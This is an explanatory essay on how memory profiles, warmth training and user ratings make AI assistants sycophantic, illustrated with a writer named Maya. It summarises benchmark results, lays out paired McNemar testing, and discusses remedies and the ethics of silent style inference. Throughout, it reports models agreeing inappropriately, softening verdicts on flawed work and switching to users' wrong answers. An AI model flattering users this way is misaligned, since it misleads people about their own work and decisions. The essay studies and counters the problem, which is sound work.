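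A neutral rubric gave a rate of 37.89 percent, so emphasizing a quality added only about 2 points. The researchers had also picked these qualities because they seemed likely to produce sycophancy. When they tried 20 qualities chosen at random, some raised inappropriate agreement and others lowered it. The experiment shows that a badly worded rubric can make a model more sycophantic, but not how often this happens in real products. Larger models might also respond differently.

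### What a user's profile does to the answer

For the third explanation, the researchers gave SycoDrift messages to 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They presented the messages either alone or after a one-paragraph profile of the user, a conversation of about 32,000 tokens, or both. The technical conversations consisted of unrelated questions about mathematics, science and coding.

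| What came before the user's message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Her profile | +6.97 |
| Her profile, then a long conversation with her | +3.53 |
| Her profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| A long personal conversation, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| A long technical conversation, no profile | −1.45 |

Another user's profile made little difference, so something in this user's profile led the models to agree with her. But a personal conversation raised agreement even when it came from a different invented user, so the models were also responding to personal talk in general.

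The profile mattered most when it came directly before the message. The technical conversation alone lowered agreement by 1.45 points. Adding a profile before it raised agreement by 3.87 points, a little over half the effect of the profile alone. This is a problem for memory systems because many supply the profile with every request, including the first message of a new chat.

All 14 models became more agreeable when they had the profile, but the increase was only 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, an older and smaller model. A profile that is nearly harmless with one model could therefore cause real problems with another, so a company that changes models would need to test again. The average increase was almost the same for high stakes (6.99 points) and medium stakes (6.94).

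Even without a user profile, the models agreed inappropriately in 34.2 percent of cases when the user seemed to want validation or was defensive, compared with 14.0 percent when the user invited criticism. An assistant can thus become more agreeable in response to cues in a single message.

These figures probably overstate the effect on real users. The invented users express their views more clearly and consistently than most people do, and the researchers wrote each message to be relevant to its user's profile. The conversations were also fixed in advance, and each model gave only one reply. Users couldn't push back, change their minds or reward the model for agreeing, so the test can't show whether the effect grows over months. The main grader was a Gemini model, and it graded answers from other models as well as from Gemini models.

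A two-week study with real users by Jain and colleagues also found that memory profiles often increased agreement. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't vary a stored preference about style, such as "likes warm comments", separately from the rest of a profile. Their result shows that knowing who a user is can bias an assistant's judgment, but not whether knowing how she likes to be answered has the same effect.

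### Whether warmth itself is to blame

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether making five models warmer would worsen their judgment. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style, then trained the models on the rewritten conversations. They then asked the models questions with known answers, covering general facts, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

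The warmer models' error rates were 7.43 percentage points higher on average. The difference was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. Most of the models still did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a company that ran only those tests might have missed the increase in errors.

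Training in any style can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style. These models made about as many errors as the originals, or fewer. Telling a model to be warm, without training it, also made it somewhat less accurate, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

The warm rewrites may have changed more than the tone. The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) used GPT-4o to write them, with instructions to preserve every fact but also to validate the user's feelings and offer reassurance and encouragement. If the original reply contained a warning, added reassurance could weaken it without altering a fact. The models may therefore have learned to reassure people as well as to sound friendly.

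Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the training conversations caused much of the decline. They gathered 15,870 conversations from the same public source and trained three small models on them, once with the original replies and once with warm rewrites. The original replies often did at least as much harm as the warm ones. On a test of resistance to common falsehoods, for instance, both versions lowered one model's score from 0.74 to 0.65.

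Model size may explain why this seems to conflict with the cold-style experiment. Ibrahim and colleagues ran that experiment only on their three larger models, while Shi and colleagues trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, only the smallest model lost general knowledge after warmth training. Almost any training of this kind may harm small models, while in larger ones the harm may come more from warmth itself. Testing this would require running both comparisons on the same models.

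Shi and colleagues' other results suggest that warmth may still be part of the problem. They built a smaller training set that resembled the tests more closely. Training on its warm answers did much less damage overall, but all three models still became less honest on a test of whether they contradict their own beliefs under pressure. When the researchers instead matched the tone to the task, using a firm tone for users who wanted agreement and a warm one for emotional support, honesty fell less in two models and rose in the third.

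Warm training on the smaller set didn't make the models more sycophantic, but they had almost no room to get worse. Before any training, they gave the sycophantic answer about 94 to 96 percent of the time on the test that Shi and colleagues used.

In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, participants saw an approving or disapproving reply in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. Approval made people more certain that they had been right, and the style made no significant difference. A company therefore couldn't make a flattering assistant safe by giving it a neutral style.

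Training a model to be warm can evidently damage its judgment, especially if the examples teach it to reassure people who need correcting. But none of these studies shows that a warm answer has to be less honest.

### A warm tone and a softened verdict

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) separately scores whether an assistant's judgments follow the evidence and whether it acknowledges what the user has said about her feelings and circumstances. Under sustained pressure, the eight models tested tended to give in to the user or, when told to put accuracy first, to become cold.

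Suppose Maya shares a chapter and says she is about to send it to an agent. The shipwreck scene is excellent, but nothing happens in the first twelve pages. The assistant could reply in at least three ways:

- "The shipwreck is gripping, and I can see how much work you've put in. You might look at the pacing in a few places."
- "The shipwreck is gripping, and I can see how much work you've put in. But I wouldn't send this yet, because nothing happens in the first twelve pages."
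- "Don't send this yet. Nothing happens in the first twelve pages."

The first two replies are equally warm, but only the second includes what she needs to know before she writes to the agent. The third differs from the second in tone but should lead her to the same decision. The first reply is sycophantic even though everything in it is true, because it obscures a serious fault with a mild suggestion. Under Pulipaka and colleagues' rules, it would fail for burying the conclusion, but the compliment about the shipwreck would be fine because the scene deserves it.

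Maya may have given the first reply a thumbs-up because its wording was kind or because it said the chapter was nearly ready. A system that saves "prefers encouraging feedback" combines the two reasons, and the next time she shares a chapter, the model may make both its wording and its verdict more encouraging.

A builder could reduce this risk by saving a narrower preference, such as "phrase criticism kindly, but do not leave it out". The system could still learn from Maya's behavior how gently to phrase criticism, but it should base its opinion of the chapter on the chapter itself, because her past ratings are not evidence of how good the chapter is.

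She might also explicitly ask for encouragement, perhaps because she has had a bad day and wants to keep writing. The assistant could then talk about the shipwreck and leave the first twelve pages for tomorrow, since she would know she was getting only part of its opinion. But if she asked that evening whether the chapter was ready to send, it should still say no.

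## Testing an adaptive style for flattery and limiting it

If nothing happens in the first twelve pages of Maya's chapter, the assistant should tell her so, even if it has learned that she enjoys warm comments. A developer can test this by asking about the same chapter twice, once with her profile and once without, and comparing the verdicts.

### Setting up a paired test

The builder needs requests whose correct verdicts are known. These can use good chapters that somebody has deliberately damaged, for example by cutting the scene that explains the ending, or real drafts on which several editors independently agree. Planted faults give more certain verdicts, but they may be easier to spot than those writers leave in by accident.

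The right verdict also must not depend on anything in the profile. If Maya once told the assistant that her slow opening parodies Victorian novels, the assistant could reasonably judge the first twelve pages differently, and the change wouldn't be evidence of flattery.

The assistant answers every request with and without the profile, while the model, instructions and wording stay the same. Assistants can answer the same question differently each time, so the builder should also run the no-profile version twice to see how many verdicts change by chance. Running the requests with a stranger's profile instead would show whether the assistant is responding to this user or to personal information in general.

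Graders then score the verdict and the tone separately, without knowing which answers used the profile. They judge the verdict by whether a reasonable reader would conclude that the chapter is ready to send, so "You might look at the pacing in a few places" counts as approval. They judge the tone by how warm the answer is. The profile should change the warmth but not the verdict.

The set also needs sound drafts, which the assistant should approve. Without them, an assistant that criticized everything would get a perfect score. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call strongly challenging a valid claim "inappropriate pushback". But the messages in their test set, SycoDrift, contain only claims they labeled as invalid, contested or unverifiable, so a model that contradicted every user would have done very well on their main measure.

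### An example with 500 flawed drafts

Suppose an assistant reviews 500 flawed drafts and wrongly approves 60 of them without the profile and 95 with it. These numbers are invented.

| | Approved with profile | Criticized with profile |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved without profile** | 45 | 15 |
| **Criticized without profile** | 50 | 390 |

The rate of wrong approvals rises from 12 to 19 percent, or 7 percentage points. To see whether chance could explain the rise, the builder can use McNemar's test, which looks only at the pairs whose verdict changed. Here 50 verdicts switched to approval and 15 switched away from it, so there are 65 such pairs. If *b* and *c* are the two kinds of switch, the statistic is

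*(b − c)² ÷ (b + c) = (50 − 15)² ÷ 65 = 1,225 ÷ 65 ≈ 18.8*

The test leaves out the other 435 drafts because an unchanged verdict gives no evidence about which way the profile shifts verdicts. If the profile had no effect, a changed verdict would be equally likely to go either way, so the builder would expect about 32 switches in each direction. A statistic above 3.84 would come up by chance less than 5 percent of the time, and one as high as 18.8 about once in 70,000 tests.

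Pairing compares each draft with itself, which makes the test more sensitive because some drafts are much more likely to be approved than others. If the builder had treated the answers as coming from two unrelated groups of 500 drafts, the equivalent statistic would have been only 9.4.

The builder can estimate the size of the effect, which McNemar's test doesn't measure, by calculating a 95 percent confidence interval. Here it runs from about 4 to 10 points. McNemar's test also assumes that the drafts are independent. If the 500 drafts were chapters from only ten novels, the real uncertainty would be greater.

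The builder should run the same test on sound drafts, especially after trying a remedy. Suppose an instruction to be more critical cuts wrong approvals from 95 to 60 but raises wrong rejections from 30 to 90 on 500 sound drafts. The assistant now makes 150 mistakes instead of 125. This might still be an improvement if sending out a bad manuscript is much worse than revising a good one, but the builder needs both error counts to judge that.

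Grading errors can hide a real effect or create a false one. If a grader gets a fraction *e* of verdicts wrong at random, the measured difference shrinks to (1 − 2*e*) times the true one. With 10 percent errors, a 7-point rise looks like 5.6 points. Errors are worse if the grader mistakes kindness for approval. If it misread 5 percent of the kindly worded rejections as approvals, a profile that changed only the tone would seem to add 22 approvals to the original 60, a false rise of 4.4 points. People should therefore check a sample of the grader's verdicts from each condition, including many on warmly worded responses.

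### A test with real conversation histories

The users in SycoDrift are invented, but Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used the histories of 38 American college students. For two weeks, the students asked a chatbot running on GPT 4.1 Mini questions they would normally ask any chatbot. They sent an average of 90 queries each, with a range of 14 to 277.

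The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts, such as whether the user was wrong to ask a friend to wear a hairnet while cooking. They adapted the conflicts from posts on a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer at fault. The models answered with no context, with a student's whole conversation, or with a memory profile that the researchers had distilled from that conversation. GPT-4o classified an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

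| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with real conversation, in points | Change with memory profile, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

The paper reports the changes as percentages, but they are regression coefficients for a 0-or-1 outcome, so they are best read as percentage points. With a profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro would find no fault with the user in roughly three-quarters of its answers. GPT 4.1 Mini had less room to get worse because it already found no fault in 73 percent of its answers.

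For three models, a short profile was associated with a much bigger increase than the full conversation it came from, possibly in part because the profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer. The researchers didn't test the instruction separately, so a builder who finds a similar increase should try changing the instruction before removing the profile.

Some models also became more sycophantic after long conversations that contained nothing about the user. The increases were 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout. A builder who compares a long history with no history could therefore mistake the effect of length for that of personalization.

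The sample of 38 students and ten conflicts is small, and the lack of a significant change for GPT 5.1 doesn't show that profiles have no effect on it. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 81.5 percent of a sample of answers. The verdicts are also debatable, because Reddit's readers judged the original posts before the researchers shortened and changed them, for example by turning romantic partners into friends. Plenty of people would also side with the person who wanted the hairnet. Debatable verdicts cast more doubt on the rates without context than on the changes between conditions, since every condition used the same ten conflicts. And because the user was supposedly wrong in all ten, the test couldn't detect needless criticism.

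A test that checks only verdicts can also miss bias in how an answer frames a subject, because an explanation can lean toward the user's side without agreeing with anything she has said. In another part of the study, students rated how closely explanations of political topics matched their own views. Giving the model the student's conversation made no significant difference on average, but the explanations matched more closely when the model had correctly inferred the student's politics.

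### Tests of later models

Later models can have the same problem. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models in March 2026. The researchers wrote conversations in which an invented user holds a mistaken belief about science, medicine or how to behave, and sticks to it when the assistant politely corrects them. The models then answered a multiple-choice question on the same subject, using either the whole conversation or notes taken from it by one of three commercial memory systems.

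The researchers measured how often a model switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without context. In 29 of the 30 combinations of model, memory system and question set, models switched more often with the notes than with the whole conversation. On moral questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched in 1.6 percent of cases with the conversation and 40.2 percent with notes from the memory system Mem0. GPT-5.2 went from 6.1 to 41.0 percent. The effect was much smaller for science and medicine, where GPT-5.2 went from 1.5 to 4.3 percent.

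The researchers also used McNemar's test on the GPT-5.2 results. The increase on moral questions was clear for all three memory systems. On science questions, a rise of 1.5 points with one system was too small to distinguish from chance, even with almost 400 questions and five runs.

These rates suggest that a builder shouldn't take GPT 5.1's result as a sign that newer models have solved the problem. They don't describe everyday use, because each question was about the subject the user had just been wrong about. They also don't show that GPT-5.2 is more easily swayed than GPT 5.1, since the two studies asked different things.

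*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an even higher figure. Half of the 18 models tested failed on at least 97 percent of the sycophancy cases. But the researchers had used a search program to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, then kept those that also made other models fail. Such cases are useful for finding weaknesses, but measuring how often real users get flattered requires a representative sample of their requests.

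*PersistBench* also includes 100 cases in which the assistant should use its memory. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on these cases, while GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rate for sycophancy. A company that compares models on only one of these scores could choose a different model depending on which score it uses.

### Keeping the profile out of a verdict

The most direct remedy is to withhold the profile from the model when a user asks for an evaluation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that profiles increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 points on average. They suggest withholding or rewriting profiles when a task calls for correction, but they didn't test a system that decides when to do this.

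If a system recognized every request where it should leave out memory, it could score roughly as well as a model without memory. In *OP-Bench*, GPT-4o-mini scored 81 out of 100 for resisting users' factual errors when it had no memory, and between 38 and 44 with four different memory systems. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 89 to between 56 and 62.

A real system would miss some requests for an evaluation. In the example with 500 drafts, the profile caused 35 extra wrong approvals. If the system recognized 90 percent of the requests and missed the others at random, about 3 or 4 of those approvals would remain. But the misses probably wouldn't be random. "Is this ready to send?" is easier to recognize than "Finally finished! Sending it tomorrow!", which contains no question, and the second writer may need the criticism more.

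Leaving out the profile also removes information that could improve the answer. Bensal and colleagues included some conversations in which the user had been right. When given the conversation or notes from it, GPT-5.2 corrected 72 to 87 percent of its wrong answers to moral questions. It had missed only about ten, so the percentages are rough, but context can clearly correct a model as well as mislead it. For Maya, the assistant would need to keep the plot of her earlier chapters and leave out her taste for encouragement.

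Filtering memories has worked less well than leaving them all out. *OP-Bench* tested five methods that either ask the model to judge which memories are relevant or condense the memories before it answers. Some raised the overall score by up to 20 percent but lowered performance on a separate memory test by up to 8.5 percent. Others maintained performance on the memory test but raised the overall score by at most 6.7 percent. None came close to the overall score without memory. Fewer than a quarter of the questions behind that score test sycophancy, so the effect on flattery alone could be larger or smaller.

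The system could also generate two answers, one with the profile and one without, and compare their verdicts before the user sees either. If they differ, it could keep the verdict from the answer without the profile and use the profile only for the wording. Jain and colleagues suggest that models might detect sycophancy with this kind of comparison, but they didn't build or test it. Generating both answers would take roughly twice the compute, which may be acceptable for a manuscript about to go to an agent. The comparison also wouldn't catch flattery the model learned in training, because both answers would contain it.

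### Changing what the memory stores

Bensal and colleagues traced much of the problem to the way memory systems record conversations. In one conversation, a mother said it was fine to delay changing a diaper if the baby wasn't upset, and the assistant raised a concern about the baby's skin health. Mem0 recorded her opinion but left out the assistant's objection. A model that had answered a related question correctly then switched to the wrong answer.

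The researchers tried three changes to Mem0. They added a warning that memories might contain opinions or misconceptions, made the system take notes on the assistant's replies as well as the user's, or replaced the notes with short summaries of what both sides had said. They also checked how well each version remembered facts from long conversations:

| Version of Mem0 | Switched to user's wrong answer, moral questions | Switched to user's wrong answer, science questions | Facts recalled correctly |
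|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 41.0% | 4.3% | 73.6% |
| With a warning | 26.5% | 2.4% | 72.6% |
| Notes on both sides | 20.3% | 2.2% | 75.2% |
| Summaries of both sides | 12.8% | 1.3% | 75.7% |

This is the best evidence here for a remedy, because the researchers compared each change with the same unchanged system and measured its effect on recall. Recall fell by one point with the warning but rose slightly with the other two changes. The summaries were about as short as ordinary notes, so their advantage didn't come from giving the model more text. With summaries, the model still gave in on moral questions about twice as often as with the full conversation.

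None of the three versions is ready for a real product. To make Mem0 take notes on the assistant's replies, the researchers labeled those replies as the user's messages, so Mem0 sometimes recorded that the user held conflicting views. There was no way to update old information in the summaries, which would become a problem over months. The researchers tested the changes only on Mem0, and their results cover users who were wrong. A summary that keeps every objection might make an assistant too ready to contradict someone who is right.

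A remedy more specific to response style would be to store how a user likes to receive criticism separately from what she believes. The assistant could then follow the note "phrase criticism kindly" when it reviews Maya's chapter, without also reading that she considers her prologue essential. This seems promising because the notes that misled models in Bensal and colleagues' experiment recorded beliefs. But neither that experiment nor those by Jain and colleagues and by Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested a profile containing only style preferences.

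A builder could test this by having the model review the same drafts with no profile, with style only, with beliefs only, and with both. If wrong approvals rose only when the profile contained beliefs, separating style from beliefs would be enough. If they also rose with style alone, the builder would have to reword the style entry or withhold it too. Style alone could have this effect, since even conversations with no personal details made some models more sycophantic.

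### Limiting what ratings can train

Leaving out a profile doesn't help if ratings have already taught the model to flatter everyone. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal OpenAI added before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the obvious thing to limit. OpenAI says the signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A company could have people examine answers that got a thumbs-down, without rewarding the model for every thumbs-up.

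The training system could also check each verdict separately before letting ratings influence style. Suppose the model writes four reviews of a flawed chapter, two of which wrongly approve it. The system would discard those two, then use ratings to choose between the others. Readers' preference for a kind tone could still shape the model, but their ratings couldn't reward it for wrongly approving the chapter. This requires a reliable check, which is easier to build for arithmetic than for novels.

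Bhattacharjee and colleagues also recommend changing the data. Companies could recruit a more representative group of raters, then check whether the preferred answers too often agree with users who are wrong. If so, companies could give those examples less weight. The researchers didn't train a model on rebalanced data, so they haven't measured how much this would help.

OpenAI's account of the April update doesn't include a controlled test. Such a test would train two copies of a model on the same data, but use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal for only one. It would then give both copies the same drafts, some flawed and some sound.

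### Written rules and checks before release

A company can also set a written rule that its assistant may adapt its tone but not its judgment. OpenAI publishes rules for its models' behavior in the Model Spec. OpenAI says this document explicitly discouraged sycophancy when the company released the April 2025 update, and that the experts who tried the model beforehand knew the document well. OpenAI later wrote that stating its goals "isn't enough on its own" and that it needed strong evaluations to back them up.

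A company can use a paired test to check whether an assistant follows such a rule. The test presents the same flawed draft twice, changing only the user's profile. If the verdict changes, the assistant has broken the rule, even if each answer sounds reasonable on its own.

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behavior, even if users in an A/B test liked the model, and planned an optional trial phase for some releases to get feedback from volunteers. These measures address what went wrong in April, but the May 2025 account describes only plans, so it can't show how well they worked. The optional trial may also attract people who like the new model, which would make it a poor substitute for a test with known verdicts.

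### Watching for drift over months

A test before release can't detect a change that develops as the assistant learns about a user. Jain and colleagues expect models to mirror users more strongly over periods longer than two weeks, but they didn't test this. A company could test it by saving the profiles of users who agree to take part and running the same drafts with each profile every month.

The test drafts have to stay the same, because if the company looked only at how often the assistant praised Maya's latest chapters, it couldn't tell whether the assistant was flattering her more or her writing was improving. The company should also keep these drafts out of the training data, since a model that had learned the right verdicts on them would do well on the test without being any more candid elsewhere.

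The company may also replace the model during those months. To find out what caused a change, it could test the January and June profiles with both the January and June models. If the January model approves more flawed drafts with the June profile than with the January profile, something in the profile has changed its verdicts. If the June model approves more flawed drafts than the January model when both use the January profile, the model update is at least partly responsible.

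Repeated testing produces false alarms. Even if nothing had changed, a company that ran 12 independent monthly tests at the usual 5 percent threshold would have a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the threshold by 12 would bring this chance back to about 5 percent, but McNemar's statistic would then have to exceed about 8.2 instead of 3.84. The example with 500 drafts would still exceed this easily, but a smaller drift might take several months to detect.

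## Whether users know a style was chosen for them, and whether that wrongs them

Maya sees the comments on her chapters but not these tests. Unless somebody tells her otherwise, she will probably assume that any writer who shared the same pages would get much the same reply. Even an assistant that passed every test would have inferred how she wants to be answered and acted on it without telling her. Some people would find this no more troubling than a waiter guessing that she wants to be left alone, while others would say the company had made a decision that belonged to her.

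### Four things a user might know

A person can know that personalization exists without knowing that it is on, what the system has inferred about her, or how the inference changed the answer she received.

| What Maya might know | In her case |
|---|---|
| Personalization exists | Some assistants adjust their answers to the person asking |
| It is on | Her own assistant does this with her |
| What the system inferred | It recorded that she likes warm comments on her drafts |
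| How this changed the answer | Without that record, it would have told her not to send the chapter yet |

Maya could learn from a newspaper that personalization exists, and from a settings page that it is on. If the assistant keeps notes she can read, she might find the style it inferred for her there. To learn how that inference changed an answer, she would need to see the reply she would have got without it, which normally nobody has, not even the company.

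Her options depend on which of these she knows. Knowing that some assistants adapt might make her a little wary of praise. If she knew that hers was adapting, she could turn the feature off, and if she knew what it had inferred, she could correct it. But she would need the comparison to know whether to trust today's verdict on the chapter.

### What people know about feeds and chatbot memory

Researchers first asked these questions about social media. A 2015 study by Motahhare Eslami and colleagues found that 25 of 40 Facebook users did not know that an algorithm selected the posts in their news feed. Some had attributed a friend's absence from the feed to the friendship itself. Maya could make the same kind of mistake if she took a lack of criticism as evidence of her chapter's quality.

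Pew Research Center surveyed 963 American adults with Facebook accounts for its 2019 report *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data*. Pew sent them to the page where Facebook listed the interests and traits it had assigned to them. About three-quarters had not known that the list existed, and about half were uncomfortable with it, although more than half said it described them accurately. Both studies were done before people used chatbots like ChatGPT, and public awareness may have grown a good deal since.

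For chatbots, awareness seems to fall as the questions get more specific. Of 20 participants in a software-development study, *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), 17 were familiar with ChatGPT's personalization, 15 knew that information could pass between conversations, and only 12 were familiar with features such as Memory or Temporary Chat. Even in a random sample of users, 12 out of 20 would be compatible with a true share of about 40 to 80 percent. People who take part in software studies probably also know more about such features than most users.

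DuckDuckGo, which offers a rival chat service, surveyed 1,944 American adults on a related subject in June 2026. A majority did not know that most chat services train on users' conversations by default, as PPC Land reported in *DuckDuckGo survey finds 56% of AI enthusiasts confide secrets to chatbots* (2026). Someone could know about training without knowing that her own assistant adapts to her, or the reverse.

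Interviews give a better sense of what people believe. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, spoke to 18 Chinese users aged 19 to 27, mostly about ChatGPT. Some thought memory lasted for only one conversation. Others thought their chats became part of the model's training data. A third group, often with some technical background, described a system that summarizes conversations and picks out points to keep, which is closer to how these products work. Many said they didn't really know, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature.

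These beliefs affect what people do. A user who thinks that memory ends with the conversation may start a new chat to get a fresh opinion, without realizing that her profile carries over. One participant complained that ChatGPT shows when it has updated a memory but not which memories it used in an answer. Several wanted to see what a system had inferred about them, and one also wanted to know how confident it was. Another hoped that a model would remember the knowledge he or she needed, but not habits or ways of speaking, which was the closest anyone came to discussing style.

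The notes ChatGPT saves, mostly without being asked, can be quite personal. According to the Indian newspaper Mint, Dash and colleagues classed about half of the entries they examined as containing psychological insights, such as personality traits, motivations and goals.

People can sometimes tell that a chatbot has information about them. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a trial at Google DeepMind, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. The chatbot had summaries of the earlier conversations for one group, a description of the participant based on a questionnaire for another, and neither for a third. Afterward, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed with four statements, including "The AI assistant's responses felt personalised specifically to me" and "The AI assistant seemed to know me well."

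Average ratings were 0.80 points higher with the summaries and 0.94 points higher with the questionnaire than with neither. These are fairly large differences between groups, but an individual could easily misjudge whether their chatbot was personalized. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person whose chatbot had the summaries would have only about a 68 percent chance of rating it as more personalized than a randomly chosen person whose chatbot had neither. The researchers had told the chatbots to use facts that people had stated and not to speculate, so the trial can't show whether anyone would notice an inferred style.

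Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, asked participants the most direct question about awareness: "Did you know that ChatGPT had this memory feature?" Their paper was about something else and doesn't report the answers. Participants had also just opened their memory settings when they were asked, which may have made some of them feel they had known about the feature all along.

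None of these studies included a question about whether users knew an assistant had inferred a response style for them, so the studies don't show how many knew. Asking wouldn't be enough, because people can't report a change they haven't noticed. Researchers could instead show each user two replies to a request that user had made, one in the inferred style and one in the default, and ask which the assistant would normally give. If users picked correctly about half the time, they would be guessing.

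### Why an adapted style is hard to notice

A user normally gets one answer and never sees the alternative. Wang and colleagues had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste identical questions into their own accounts, then put the same questions to the underlying models with no account attached. When asked which five companies the person might like, the models recommended Tesla 93 percent of the time with no account and 35 percent of the time in people's own accounts. Some of this difference may come from other features of the chat products, such as hidden instructions. Either way, a person whose list left out Tesla had no way of knowing that the same model nearly always included it when it had no information about the user.

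Personalized answers can also seem sensible on their own. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) gave ChatGPT either Republican-leaning or Democratic-leaning opinions on guns, abortion, diversity programs and vaccination, without naming a party, then asked eight questions on other subjects in new chats. Answers for the Republican-leaning persona mentioned "economy" and "local" more often, while those for the Democratic-leaning persona mentioned "democracy" and "global" more often. The study was small and used invented users, and some of the variation was random. But a person who read only one set of answers would have had little reason to suspect that the emphasis depended on opinions she had shared earlier.

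When an assistant uses a remembered fact, the fact often appears in the reply. In *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study, a stress-management chatbot referred to measurements from participants' wearable devices, and 40.7 percent of those participants praised its memory or its use of their data. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of AI companions, users distinguished between a reply that contains something from the past, one that makes the connection explicit, and one that announces that it remembers. A missing criticism can't do any of these, and a warmer tone need not, so Maya may take the tone for the assistant's usual manner.

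People may respond to personalization without being aware of it. In an exploratory analysis, Akbulut and colleagues found that the number of personal details people shared rose faster over five days if the chatbot had summaries of their earlier conversations. But those people didn't describe their conversations as more intimate than other participants did.

Many people who get a personalized answer might have preferred the ordinary one, but they have no chance to compare the two. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), annotators compared answers written with and without memory. They preferred the answer with memory in 38.7 percent of comparisons and the one without it in 41.9 percent, and judged the rest about equal. When the researchers told the models to personalize aggressively, annotators chose the answer without memory 49.3 percent of the time. The results differed between models,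 and they concern memory in general rather than style.

### The argument that silent inference wrongs the user

It is possible to wrong people without harming them. If a friend reads Maya's diary and puts it back, her life may go on exactly as before, but most people would say that he has wronged her. Similarly, someone who thinks that silent inference wrongs users doesn't have to show that the inference was mistaken or that the answers got worse. The argument would run roughly as follows:

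1. An assistant's candor affects what people learn about themselves and their work.
2. People have a claim to decide how much they learn about such things.
3. An assistant that infers how candid to be, and keeps quiet about it, makes that decision for them.
4. It therefore needs their knowledge or consent.

This argument appeals to autonomy, meaning a person's authority over her own life. Its strength depends on which aspect of style the assistant has inferred.

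The first premise is clearly true of criticism. If the assistant doesn't mention that nothing happens in the first twelve pages, Maya may send the chapter to an agent believing it is ready. Warmth matters less, since a kind reply can contain the same verdict as a cold one.

The first premise may also apply to length, because short answers have less room for warnings. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested this by changing only what an assistant remembered about a user and counting the answers that left out a critical item without telling her. In one version, the model wrote the memory itself after an unrelated chat in which the user had said that paperwork was stressful. The paper's subtitle states its conclusion: "Stored Preferences Silently Remove Decision-Critical Information". If so, a stored preference for short answers can also determine what the user gets to know.

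The second premise is strong for criticism of Maya's draft. The book is hers, and she will bear the consequences of sending it out too early. For much the same reason, doctors often ask patients how much they want to know about a diagnosis. Her claim to decide isn't absolute, since she could tell an editor to use his judgment. She may also have some claim over how warmly an assistant addresses her, but few people would say a librarian wronged them by choosing to answer in two sentences. A hedonist would accept the premise only as a rule of thumb, to follow when letting people decide makes their lives more pleasant.

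The third premise is weakest for length. Maya can see that an answer is short and ask for more, so the decision is still largely hers. She can object to a warm tone just as easily, though she doesn't know why she is getting it. With criticism, the decision is not hers, because she can't reverse it without knowing that the assistant made it. This holds even if she would have chosen the same style.

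The conclusion also combines two requirements: telling Maya what the assistant inferred, and getting her consent, which would mean asking her and accepting a refusal. If she knows that the assistant is holding back criticism and can easily change this, leaving the setting alone comes close to deciding for herself. But Sunstein emphasizes that people leave settings alone out of inertia, so her silence isn't conclusive evidence that she agrees. The argument is a good reason to tell her, but a weaker reason to always ask first. It also applies far more to withheld criticism and missing warnings than to friendliness or brevity as such.

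### Tact, defaults and settings

People adapt their tone to one another all the time without asking. Maya's friends choose their words when they comment on her novel, and it would be absurd for them to ask permission first. Some users may also not want an assistant to announce that it is adapting its style. One participant in the companion study said, "If he can remember on his own, I feel more immersed."

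This seems a good defense of adapting wording, but Maya knows that her friends are tactful, and roughly how tactful each one is. She can discount praise from her mother and take the same words more seriously from a teacher who rarely gives any. She can't make that adjustment for an assistant if she doesn't know it is being tactful. The company may also earn money when she comes back, while her friends usually don't. Even a friend's tact has limits. If a friend thought the chapter wasn't ready but told her it was nearly there on the day she meant to send it, that friend would owe her an apology.

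Another objection is that someone chooses every default. If the assistant inferred nothing, Maya would get the company's standard level of candor, which she didn't choose either. A guess based on evidence about her seems no worse than a setting that ignores such evidence.

Other people can check a shared default more easily than a style inferred for one user. OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update within days. If an assistant flatters only Maya, journalists and researchers who try it from their own accounts won't see what she sees. But this difference only makes a bad inference harder to catch. A shared default also affects what people learn about their work, so anyone who accepts the argument should probably want companies to disclose how candid their defaults are too.

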